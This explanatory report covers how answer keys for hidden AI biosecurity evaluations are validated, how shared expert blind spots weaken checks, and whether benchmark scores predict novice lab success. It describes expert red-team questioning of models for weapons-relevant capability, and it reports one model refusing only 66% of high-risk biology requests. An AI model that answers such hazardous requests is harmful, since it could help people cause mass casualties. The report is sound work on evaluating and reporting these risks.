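Select agents are pathogens and toxins that US law restricts because they could seriously threaten public health or agriculture. At the end of 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had approved 8,902 people for access to them. This is a useful public count of people the US government allows to handle dangerous biology, but it doesn't measure their skill. Approval depends on an FBI records check for things like serious criminal convictions, and the check is valid for three years. It ruled out only 18 people in 2024. Some of those approved work only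 on diseases of crops or livestock.

These people worked at 230 registered organisations. Of these, 119 had registered for the agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse, and only eight had approval for work in a maximum-containment laboratory.

A calculation with invented proportions shows how quickly the requirements shrink the pool. Suppose one in 50 of the 8,902 has used the technique in a particular item, which leaves 178 people. If a third of them are willing and have their employer's permission, 59 remain. If a fifth of those are excluded because they have a stake in the result, 47 remain, and if half of those can't get the necessary clearance, the owner has about 24 candidates. That is more than enough for two blind checks, but not for the 43 experts per item that reliable item statistics would require.

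The real number of possible checkers could be much larger for items about ordinary virology, because many people who know the methods have never needed select-agent approval and other countries have their own specialists. For items about the rarest techniques, the number could be close to zero.

In practice, owners and developers have used small panels:

| Task | Experts |
|---|---|
| Writing questions for the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 68 |
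| Setting the human baseline on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench | 12 |
| Anthropic's expert assessments of Claude Mythos 5.1 | Perhaps fewer than 10 |
| SecureBio's manual assessment of GPT-5.5 | 3 |
| Grading answers to RAND's BioTAQ | 3 |
| Checking the autograder on OpenAI's long-form threat questions | 1 |

The three people who assessed GPT-5.5 were SecureBio staff with PhDs and a combined 36 years of lab experience. They spent about 22 hours questioning the model.

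Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agreed but objected that the conclusion depended too heavily on a few people's judgement. Only three experts had given feedback on chemical weapons.

OpenAI recruited 453 scientists to review LifeSciBench, so developers can find many biologists. But they are short of people who know a particular hazardous method and whom the test's owner trusts to see questions about it.

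### The same few organisations

Reed and colleagues list in a table who supplied the chemical and biological tests in three leading model reports from 2025. The table leaves out the public Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy set, which Google DeepMind also used.

| Supplier | OpenAI o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | Virology test | Virology test, long-form virology, creative biology | Virology test |
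| FutureHouse | ProtocolQA, which OpenAI adapted | Four sets on lab skills | Three sets on lab skills |
| Gryphon Scientific | Long-form threat questions, tacit knowledge | None | None |
| Deloitte | None | Bioweapons knowledge | None |
| Faculty, a British AI company | None | Short computational tasks, with Anthropic | None |

SecureBio and FutureHouse appear in all three reports. Gryphon and Deloitte are hardly separate sources, since Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024.

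The pattern continues in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5* report, whose tests include ProtocolQA and a multiple-response virology test. A widely used test also attracts more users. TakeOverBench's makers chose to track models' VCT scores on its *Biological weapons development* page because the major labs share that test.

LatchBio is one of the newer suppliers. xAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) reports that the company tested Grok 4.6 on its own sets of biology questions and hazardous requests. A second supplier brings different question writers, but they may have trained in the same laboratories as the first supplier's writers.

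### When one circle writes, checks and interprets

Suppose the PCR item's author and both validators learned the technique in laboratories where primer-dimers were rare. The author forgets to give the length of the band. The validators assume it is full length and answer "contaminated reagent", so the item passes. The experts who set the human baseline come from similar laboratories and give the same answer. When a model answers "primer-dimer", an analyst with a similar background attributes this to the model's lack of practical experience. None of these people notices that the question is incomplete, though someone who deals with primer-dimers every week might have spotted it immediately.

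SecureBio fills several of these roles. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrote the tests, ran them, had its own staff question the models and interpreted the results. Two of its staff members are also among the eight people who wrote STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, and that group consulted 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 wanted a third party to assess the model's biological risks, and they gave a SecureBio report as their example of how to do it.

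An evaluator that needs developers to grant it access and license its tests has a reason to stay on good terms with them. SecureBio says it kept control of its methods when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published unflattering results. The model refused only 66% of high-risk biology requests, while the best models refuse over 90%. Publishing this is some evidence that SecureBio's findings are independent of the developer, but not that the answer keys are right, because honest people can make the same mistake.

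SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* complains that developers often decide what evaluators may test and don't have to act on the findings. It wants the US government to require independent biological testing of any model it buys or deploys. Such a rule would make evaluators less dependent on developers' goodwill, and would probably also bring SecureBio more work. But if the new evaluators hired the same biologists, the answer keys would be just as likely to contain mistakes that those biologists share.

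Government oversight can have the same problem. The Scientist's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* describes a 2017 review in which the US Government Accountability Office criticised the select-agent program's lack of independence. The program supervised laboratories belonging to the two agencies that ran it.

### Ten validators can count as three

If validators tend to make the same mistakes, adding more of them helps less than it seems. The effective number of independent validators is:

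n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Suppose n validators each make an estimate with variance σ². If their errors are independent, the average of their estimates has variance σ²/n. If the average correlation between their errors is r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, the same as for n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent validators. For ten validators and r = 0.3, n_eff is 10/3.7, or about 2.7. Even a thousand validators would count as only about 3.3, because n_eff can't exceed 1/r.

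The formula describes averages, such as several graders' mean score, and only roughly indicates how much a vote is worth. For true-or-false statements, the earlier formula for how often two models are wrong together is more direct, and it works just as well for an author and a validator.

Suppose the author and the validator each judge 98% of statements correctly, and every disagreement ends with the right answer. About 18% of ten-statement answer keys contain a mistake before the check. The last column of the table shows how many still contain one after it.

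| Correlation between errors | Effective number of ten validators | Keys still wrong after one validator's check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 8.5 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 9.7% |

At a correlation of 0.3, the check still removes two-thirds of the bad keys, but it leaves about 15 times as many as an independent check would. A second validator from the same circle would find fewer of the rest, because people in that circle tend to share these mistakes.

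There is no published estimate of r for people who check hazardous-biology items, so 0.3 is only an illustration.

### What happened when 27 people wrote the same program

Keeping validators apart stops them from copying each other, but it doesn't make their mistakes independent. The classic evidence comes from software, where engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions, and using the output that most of them agreed on. They expected this to be very reliable if the teams made different mistakes.

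Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before all 27 ran on the same million test cases. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of another program they had checked thoroughly.

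Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities shared faults, and about half of all the faults appeared in more than one program. One part of the task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. Several students checked for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This resembles the flaw in the PCR item, where the author thought of one explanation for the band and missed another. Experience didn't prevent such mistakes, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

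Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch one person's slips more easily than widespread misconceptions. If the same is true of test items, shared mistakes will make up a growing proportion of the errors that remain after each review.

The experiment also supports using a second checker. According to the published counts, an average program failed on 702 of the million cases, while an average pair failed together on only 13. If the errors had been independent, the average pair would have failed together on fewer than one, so the second program was much less effective than the theory predicted but still very useful.

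If all the programs had been equally reliable, these figures would imply a correlation of only about 0.02. When individual mistakes are rare, even a small correlation can account for nearly all the shared mistakes.

The experiment used one small programming problem, so it can't supply a value of r for biologists. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, also argue that engineers can't assume independence, and that no experiment can establish it where failures must be extremely rare. Biology tests don't need that level of reliability, so their owners could measure the correlation. They could give two groups of validators harmless items with well-established answers, then compare how often people make the same mistake within each group and across the two.

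### Which blind spots might biologists share?

Several shared blind spots are plausible. The facts in the middle column are reasons to check for them, but nobody has shown that any of these blind spots has led to wrong answer keys.

| Possible blind spot | Documented | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| The same training and literature | SecureBio asks contributors for at least a year of graduate-level lab research | They learned the same mistakes |
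| Western academic laboratories | The five suppliers in the earlier table are American or British | Laboratories elsewhere would give different answers |
| A focus on viruses | The VCT and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) cover only viruses | The circle would miss more errors in questions about bacteria or toxins |
| Shared assumptions about threats | One panel of experts chose the pathogens for the HPCT, and the major labs share the VCT | The experts overlooked something important |
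| Loss of unpublished know-how | The number of organisations registered for select agents fell from 276 in the 2017 review to 230 at the end of 2024 | Skills disappeared that nobody had written down |

The focus on viruses is the best documented. SecureBio's three assessors specialised in virology and microbiology, with particular experience of viruses. By contrast, nine of the ten select agents most often registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention are bacteria. This suggests that many people with relevant lab experience work outside the tests' main subject. However, registrations don't measure danger, and an organisation that works on preventing pandemics has good reason to study viruses.

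Shared training could do more damage to the answer keys because it affects every topic. If a popular textbook contains a mistake, the author and both validators may repeat it, and a literature search may seem to confirm it. AI could make this worse, because validators who consult the same chatbot without saying so will tend to share its errors, and the owner may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

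Assumptions about threats mostly affect which questions get written. A validator who answers the items one by one has no reason to notice a missing topic.

### Ways to widen the pool

Two validators with different backgrounds can be slightly better than five with similar backgrounds, and three fewer people see the item. By the formula above, two people whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 1.8 independent validators, while five people with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7.

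Industry could supply some validators. Companies hold 13% of the select-agent approvals, and people who make vaccines or diagnostic tests may have run a routine method thousands of times. But their employers may refuse permission or worry about revealing trade secrets. Validators from abroad could bring different habits and textbooks, but they may be unable to get a clearance, and export rules or political tensions could prevent an owner from showing them the most sensitive items.

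Government laboratories have the strongest case for handling those items. US federal organisations make up 13% of the organisations registered to work with select agents but hold 30% of the approvals (2,763). Many already have secure rooms and cleared staff. The drawbacks are delay and the chance that officials will classify the results, which would leave outsiders knowing even less than before. A government that buys or promotes AI may also have a stake in the results.

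Another approach is to split an item into harmless parts and send each to a different biologist. This can greatly increase the number of possible validators, but it hides faults in how the parts fit together. For the PCR item, one person could confirm that stray template gives a full-length band and another that primer-dimers give a short one. Both would be right, but neither would see that the question omits the band's length. Someone with access to the whole item also has to confirm that each part is harmless.

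Harmless stand-in items avoid this problem. The same authors could write 200 complete questions about safe organisms, put them through the same review, and let any qualified biologist look for mistakes. If outsiders found 20 wrong keys, the estimated error rate would be 10%, with a range of about 7% to 15%. This would be a good check on the authors and the review process, but it would not identify wrong keys in the secret test and could miss errors specific to dangerous organisms.

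Once the blind answers are in, owners can also pay one validator to argue that the answer key is wrong, with a bonus of, say, $500 for each objection an adjudicator accepts. Payment makes it easier to challenge a well-known colleague, but it also encourages quibbles that take up the adjudicator's time. Paying only for accepted objections helps with this, provided the adjudicator comes from outside the item author's circle.

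Rotating validators brings in new perspectives, but five rounds with two new validators each would show every item to ten people. At the made-up leak rate used earlier, 2% per person, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%. Using new validators for new items, and re-checking old items only when there is a specific doubt, is safer.

### The case for a small circle

Keeping the items within a small group limits leaks, and a leaked answer to a hazardous question can do irreversible harm. It also concentrates experience, because an organisation that runs the same tests on many models can compare them fairly and notice when several models' answers differ from the answer key on the same item.

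Adding checkers without the right skills can make the checking worse, because most of their objections will be to sound items. An owner who recruits outsiders just for variety may spend months investigating those objections.

Insiders can catch many errors. A second competent person from the writer's own circle, answering without seeing the key, would probably have caught most of the plain mistakes in the public tests. For an owner who hasn't yet done a blind check, doing one is more urgent than finding validators abroad.

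For routine items like those in the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the owner could easily also ask biologists from hospitals, companies and other countries to check them. For the most hazardous items, two skilled validators from different kinds of laboratory are probably the best compromise.

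## Which faults remain when every key is right?

Suppose the owner has repaired the PCR item. The question now gives the length of the band, two validators have independently reached the keyed answer, and the item hasn't leaked. It still can't show whether a model could help someone make a weapon, because any biology undergraduate knows the answer.

Test designers call this a problem of validity. A test is valid for a purpose if its scores support the conclusion people draw from them. For these tests, the conclusion is usually that a model could, or couldn't, bring an untrained person closer to causing harm. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far the field's measurements are from estimating that risk.

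A validator who sees only the item can judge the key but not whether the item matters. To judge that, validators need the information that developers should report under the STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues: which threat each test is relevant to, and what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out.

### Answering without the question

Here are four options for a multiple-choice version of the PCR item:

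> - The gel was too old.
> - The tube was too cold.
> - Stray DNA got into one of the reagents, so the enzyme had something to copy even though nobody added a template.
> - The power supply failed.

Someone who has never heard of PCR might pick the third option, because it is the longest and the only one that explains anything. To check for such shortcuts, the owner shows models the options without the question and counts how often they pick the key. With four options, random guessing scores 25%.

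In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) gave three open-weight models only the answer options, without the questions, from the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) set. This part has 1,273 public four-option questions, which experts wrote about knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself. The models scored between 50% and 55%. Always picking the longest option scored 46%.

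Memorisation probably doesn't explain this. The highest score came from Llama 3.3, whose training data reportedly ended before WMDP's release.

All three models guessed the same 405 questions correctly, or 32% of the set. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared only about 179 correct answers, so they were probably using the same clues. O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 and called the other 868 the "Robust" subset.

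They needed the subset for an experiment in which they trained small models from scratch, some of them without text about dangerous biology. These are the models' scores with the questions visible:

| Training data | All questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Strongly filtered | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |

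The guessable questions added almost ten points to the unfiltered model's score, but some of them still tested knowledge of biology. Strong filtering of biology from the training data cut the score on these questions by 24 points, compared with 8.5 on the robust ones. It should have made little difference if models had relied only on the length and wording of the answers. A model that knows some biology can often tell which of four statements is true without seeing the question. Dropping every guessable question therefore removes some that test real knowledge.

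O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version in which the model never sees the options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately and took the most probable one as its choice. This worked for 1,076 of the questions, and the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. A developer that looked only at the original 40% would have thought that much more knowledge remained after filtering.

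A rough correction for shortcuts is:

k = (s − g) / (1 − g)

Here s is the normal score, g is the score without the questions, and k is the estimated share of items the model can answer only with the question. If s is 70% and g is 25%, k is 60%. If g is 50%, k falls to 40%. The correction makes k too low when part of g comes from real knowledge, so it is best to publish both s and g.

The owner of a private multiple-choice set, such as OpenAI's tacit-knowledge questions, could run this check offline with open-weight models. Publishing the result would reveal nothing about the items. Multiple-response tests need the check too. Exact matching makes lucky guesses rare, but if a statement is true or false on its own, a model can judge it without seeing the question.

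A validator could catch some shortcuts if the coordinator first showed only the options and asked which one the validator would pick. But the experts who wrote WMDP missed many of them, and a biologist may not notice whether an answer looks right because of its length or because it is true. Giving models only the options costs less and doesn't add another person who has seen the item.

### What the items leave out

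Authors tend to write questions that have one clear answer, and owners prefer items they can safely show to validators. It is much easier to write a question about a published fact than about what to do after three weeks of confusing results.

OpenAI's newer tests are meant to fill part of this gap. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. It points out that tests built from images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of daily lab work.

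Fact questions also don't test whether a model can choose the next experiment. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this skill with 20 tasks built from the records of real drug-discovery and genomics projects. An AI agent sees what the lab knew at the time and decides what to do next. Its score is the share it meets of 20 to 22 criteria based on what the lab decided.

On LabBench, the best agents met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they knew enough to choose better. Such a model would score high on a knowledge test, even though a beginner wouldn't know which hint to give it. However, LabBench is small, and another lab might reasonably have decided differently.

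Safety concerns further limit what the tests cover. WMDP leaves out hazardous facts, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that real misuse may also require skills the test doesn't measure, such as reading images and using software tools. OpenAI's latest system card includes a test of simulated laboratory automation, which Turner says uses three benign organisms. As with Meta's questions about milder organisms, the result may not carry over to dangerous ones.

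Suppose a harmless project has four stages, and a 100-item test has 80 items on the first stage, 20 on the second and none on the other two. A model that gets 90% of the first-stage items and 20% of the second-stage items right scores 76%. If the two stages counted equally, it would score 55%. Neither score measures whether the model could help with the last two stages, and failing at either would stop the project.

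Validators who check items one at a time can't tell whether the test covers the stages where a beginner would get stuck. The test's owner could show an expert a list of the stages, with the number of items on each, and ask where a beginner would get stuck and which items test that. The expert wouldn't need to see the items, though a list of stages can be sensitive too.

Experts may not answer this question well. The planners of a 2025 laboratory trial, described below, expected beginners to struggle with growing human cells, which people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Two other tasks proved much harder than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested. An owner would learn more about where beginners get stuck by watching them attempt a harmless version of the work.

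### Keys that go out of date

For more than 30 years, biologists believed that human cells had 48 chromosomes. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan counted 46. A test item from 1950 with the key "48" would have passed a blind check by two validators, and a literature search would have supported the key.

The scientists who overturn a secret item's key don't know that the item exists, and its owner may never see their paper.

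Lab methods can change even faster than facts. Suppose a version of the PCR item asks what to replace first, and the key is the lab's shared bottle of water. If labs switch to sealed, single-use tubes of water, another reagent becomes the better answer.

Outdated keys harm the scores of new models most. A model trained on recent papers loses the mark for giving the new answer, so it looks less capable than it is, while older models still get credit for the old answer.

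Errors build up slowly as keys go out of date. In the earlier example, the safety alarm stopped working once about 13% of the keys were wrong. If every key was right at first and 2% of the remaining correct keys went out of date each year, the test would reach that point in about seven years. At 5% a year, it would take less than three. Both rates are invented, and the real rate probably varies a lot between topics.

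A validator can help if the coordinator asks, "Has this answer changed in the last five years, and what would change it again?" Someone who still works in a lab is more likely to know than someone who left for a policy job ten years ago. The owner can use the reply to set a date for the next check. To measure how well validators spot outdated answers, the owner could mix in harmless public questions whose answers have recently changed and count how many they catch.

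Writing a date into a question, such as "in 2002" in the noble-gas question from Humanity's Last Exam, keeps the key correct over time but doesn't keep the item useful. A correct answer about the best method in 2020 may be little evidence of what a model could help someone do now.

Old test results can also reveal an outdated key. If several developers' earlier models gave the keyed answer, but their newer models all give the same new answer, the item is worth rechecking.

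### Do high scores predict success in the laboratory?

The best evidence comes from a trial by Active Site, a non-profit that studies how AI affects biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, in which 153 people with little or no lab experience worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. A random 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 had only the internet.

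The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

Only four people with AI completed all three tasks, compared with five without it. In the study by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, models from about the same time helped novices far more on written tests:

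| Measure | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Growing cells in the lab | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| All three core lab tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The ratios aren't strictly comparable. The studies used different people, and the ratio for growing cells couldn't have exceeded 1.8, because 55% succeeded without AI. Even so, nobody could have predicted the laboratory results from the written scores alone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, compares the two studies and calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed.

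AI may still have helped people in the trial. For 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step, and the group succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. In an analysis added after seeing the results, the team pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

The trial was also too small for such a hard set of tasks. Its planners had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A trial would need roughly 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14%.

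### Why the written scores were so much higher

Part of the reason is that the test questions are written by experts, who use the right technical terms and include the details that matter. A beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Participants also had to learn movements and recognise healthy cells by eye. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

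Planning was an obstacle as well as hand skills. For SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026). In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials and method before starting the lab work. The original analysis suggested that 56 people had got past the choice of materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

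This raises the apparent success rate for the hands-on part from 21% to 41%. The 29 may have been more able than the others, so better advice wouldn't necessarily have brought everyone up to 41%. But models often gave wrong advice on a step that required no lab skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, so a repeat of the trial could find a larger effect.

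The UK AI Security Institute has reported more worrying results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as the internet alone. The institute also said that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first result measures plan writing, so it is closer to the written tests than to Active Site's main result. The second doesn't show how many novices would have succeeded without AI.

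SecureBio staff also question how much protection a lack of lab experience provides. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic lab skills. If so, the most demanding result in Active Site's trial could understate the risk. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says the team deliberately made the conditions very challenging.

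A single trial can't show how closely test scores track laboratory success. That would take results for several models with different scores, perhaps with a separate group of participants for each. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published one trial author's proposal to run such studies about every six months and use them to check the written tests. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to build the Virology Capabilities Test. Adding another model to a trial is fairly cheap, but four leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. That trial also tested only novices, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained team.

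### Can experts tell which knowledge matters?

The coordinator could ask validators, "Would a person who knows this be closer to success?" This would catch the PCR item and probably other trivia. The question would work better with "than someone with a search engine and YouTube" added to the end, because a hard item may be of little use if a ten-minute video teaches the same thing.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* provides some evidence on how well experts make a related judgement. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting events. For the paper, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many of Active Site's participants would complete all three core tasks.

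| Who predicted | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest to the actual results, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, so the size of these differences is uncertain. A likely explanation is that people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner.

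The virologists estimated the effect of AI more accurately. Their two medians imply that AI would make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters' medians imply twice as likely. The trial's pooled estimate was about 1.4 times. The virologists may therefore have misjudged the difficulty of the work more than the value of the help, though the trial was too small to settle this.

Predicting a success rate is also a different skill from judging whether one piece of knowledge matters. An owner could test the second skill using the harmless parts of a trial like Active Site's. Before seeing the results, validators would rank the decisions participants had to make by how much each affected the chance of success. The owner could then check the rankings against the notebooks and give the validators who ranked accurately more say over which items to keep.

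## How can outsiders tell whether withheld items were checked?

An owner can run every check described so far without telling the public. Someone reading a model report sees a score, and perhaps a sentence about expert review, but can't tell whether two specialists answered every item blind or one colleague skimmed the answer keys. An owner can describe its checks in detail without showing anyone an item.

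### What an owner can publish

Here is an invented statement about a private test of routine lab methods:

> Twelve biologists with at least three years of lab experience wrote 110 short-answer items. Two other biologists who had used the technique answered each item without seeing the answer key. At least one of them disagreed with the key on 30 items. After adjudication, we kept 8 of these unchanged, corrected the key for 7, reworded 5 and dropped 10, leaving 100 items. Two new validators answered the 12 repaired items. Two graders marked 100 model answers blind and agreed on 90 (Cohen's kappa 0.80).

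None of this would help an attacker or let a model learn an answer, but readers can learn a lot from it. The owner changed or dropped 22 of the 110 items (20%), which is similar to the rates of disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam. A report of no changes would be more worrying, because if 10% of the answer keys were wrong, two competent validators would almost certainly have found some of the errors.

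The owner could add an example item. The STREAM reporting standard (McCaslin et al.) shows how this might work for a hazardous question. Its invented example hides the pathogen and the protocol steps, but readers can still see what the task involves, roughly how much text is missing, and that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty. They can't check the answer key, though, because they would need the hidden parts to do so.

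A harmless test item that failed its first check would be more informative than a perfect one. Printing the original PCR item next to the version that gives the band length would show what the validators could notice.

In a narrow specialty, a job title and a country may be enough to identify a validator, so McCaslin and colleagues let developers leave out information that would identify individual graders.

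### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria. Some are alternatives, such as those for human graders and for autograders, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for giving all or most of the further details. These are the criteria that matter most for checking items:

| Subject | Minimum | Further details for full credit |
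|---|---|---|
| Key or rubric | Who wrote it, with their qualifications and employer | Whether anyone checked it, how, and what happened to ambiguous items |
| Human graders | Qualifications and employer | How many there were and how the developer recruited them |
| Grading | The instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per answer, and how they settled disagreements |
| Agreement between graders | Whether it was high | A statistic such as kappa, or a reason why none is suitable |
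| Autograder | Whether anyone compared it with experts or another autograder | The level of agreement, or a reason for not checking |
| Human baseline | Number of people, qualifications, scores, time limit and resources | Recruitment, margin of error, incentives and differences from the model's test |
| Example item | One item and answer, with hazardous parts removed | Whether it is typical of the test |

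All this information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer that uses the Virology Capabilities Test can't rely on SecureBio's published description of how experts reviewed the questions. This rule saves readers from searching several documents, but a developer that licenses a private test may not know how the test's owner checked the answer keys. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators fill in the parts they know best. The owner could also write one statement for each version of the test, which every developer could copy into its report.

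The standard measures only how well a developer reports its tests. A report would earn full credit for the answer key if it said, "Two of our employees, both with PhDs in virology, wrote the keys, and nobody else checked them," because this gives the writers' qualifications and employer and admits that nobody checked their work. Anyone who read that sentence would know to be cautious, but someone who saw only the total score might assume that the keys were sound.

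The criterion for answer keys also has a gap. Developers have to say whether grading was blind, but they only have to describe briefly how the key was checked. "Two independent experts reviewed every answer" could mean that the experts worked out their own answers, or that they read the author's answers and agreed with them. Asking whether the reviewers answered before seeing the key would fix this.

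### What three model reports included

Reed and colleagues checked the 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM's criteria. For most tests, two analysts separately judged every criterion, and the three authors then settled any differences. Before finishing, they also invited the companies' safety teams to object.

| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
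|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form threat questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test, a group of FutureHouse's lab-skill sets | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

Reed and colleagues took the best treatment of each criterion from any of the three reports and found that 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met, including 8 that were fully met. No single report did that well, so each company could have improved its report by copying from the others. For the virology test, for example, the Gemini report included confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two included human scores but no confidence intervals.

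The o3 report contains more information about ProtocolQA, which began as a public test, than about the secret long-form questions, which readers could not inspect. Two tests are too few to establish a pattern.

None of the reports met the other seven criteria. Among other things, they left out example questions, full details of how evaluators got the best performance from the model, and what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

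The three reports came out before STREAM existed, so the companies weren't breaking a standard they had agreed to follow. The three people who wrote the comparison had also helped write STREAM. They had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Newer reports can still have basic gaps, such as the impossible margin of error for the human experts in Meta's 2026 report.

### An honest report of a weak check

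FrontierMath shows that a good description of expert review is weak evidence that test items are correct. Its builders' 2024 account of their reviews would probably have earned full credit under STREAM's criterion for answer keys. The account may have been accurate, but the reviews very likely missed many of the errors that Epoch AI fixed two years later.

A high kappa can be misleading in the same way, since graders can agree perfectly while following a bad rubric.

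Better reporting would at least make tests easier to compare. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes a group of evaluators from China, the European Union, Britain and the United States that plans to produce a shared reporting template. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, runs the group with Concordia AI. According to NTI, reporting can show whether two results differ because the evaluators tested different systems or used different procedures, but it can't show that two methods measure the same thing.

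The group will study whether published tests give consistent scores across repeated runs and different graders. Its members may discuss only public information, so they could notice that an owner's description of its checks lacked detail, but they couldn't find a wrong answer in the key to a secret test.

### Why developers say less

The Frontier Model Forum sorts information about biology tests into three tiers:

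| Who may see it | Main contents |
|---|---|
| The public | General method, one redacted example question, participants' expertise, human scores, how the evaluator calculated results, main findings and limitations |
| Trusted experts, government agencies and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation, and ways of improving the model's performance |
| The developer, the evaluator and, where appropriate, government agencies | Private test sets, training data and specific weaknesses in the model |

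The tiers reflect preliminary thinking among the Forum's member companies, and the right tier can depend on the result. For example, if a test reveals an exploitable weakness, the Forum recommends keeping the details private until the developer fixes it.

The Forum doesn't assign checks of the answer key to any tier. The number of dropped items and the agreement between graders seem to belong in the public tier, since the Forum wants readers to have enough detail to assess the results critically. But a developer could classify the same information as "in-depth evaluation methods" and show it only to trusted experts.

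Besides protecting hazardous facts and avoiding contamination, developers have other reasons to be cautious about what they publish. Even a harmless description can draw attention to a way of misusing AI. Details of how to get the best performance from a model may help attackers or have commercial value. Staff also write model reports under tight deadlines.

These are good reasons to hide items and some methods, but not to hide how many answer keys the validators rejected. That number reveals no hazardous biology, and an owner that ran a proper check already has it. Embarrassment may be a bigger obstacle to publishing it, because an owner that admits to correcting 20% of its items could look careless next to a rival that never checked.

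The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for readers to judge a test's quality and limits. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Canadian approach still allows evaluators to withhold hazardous datasets.

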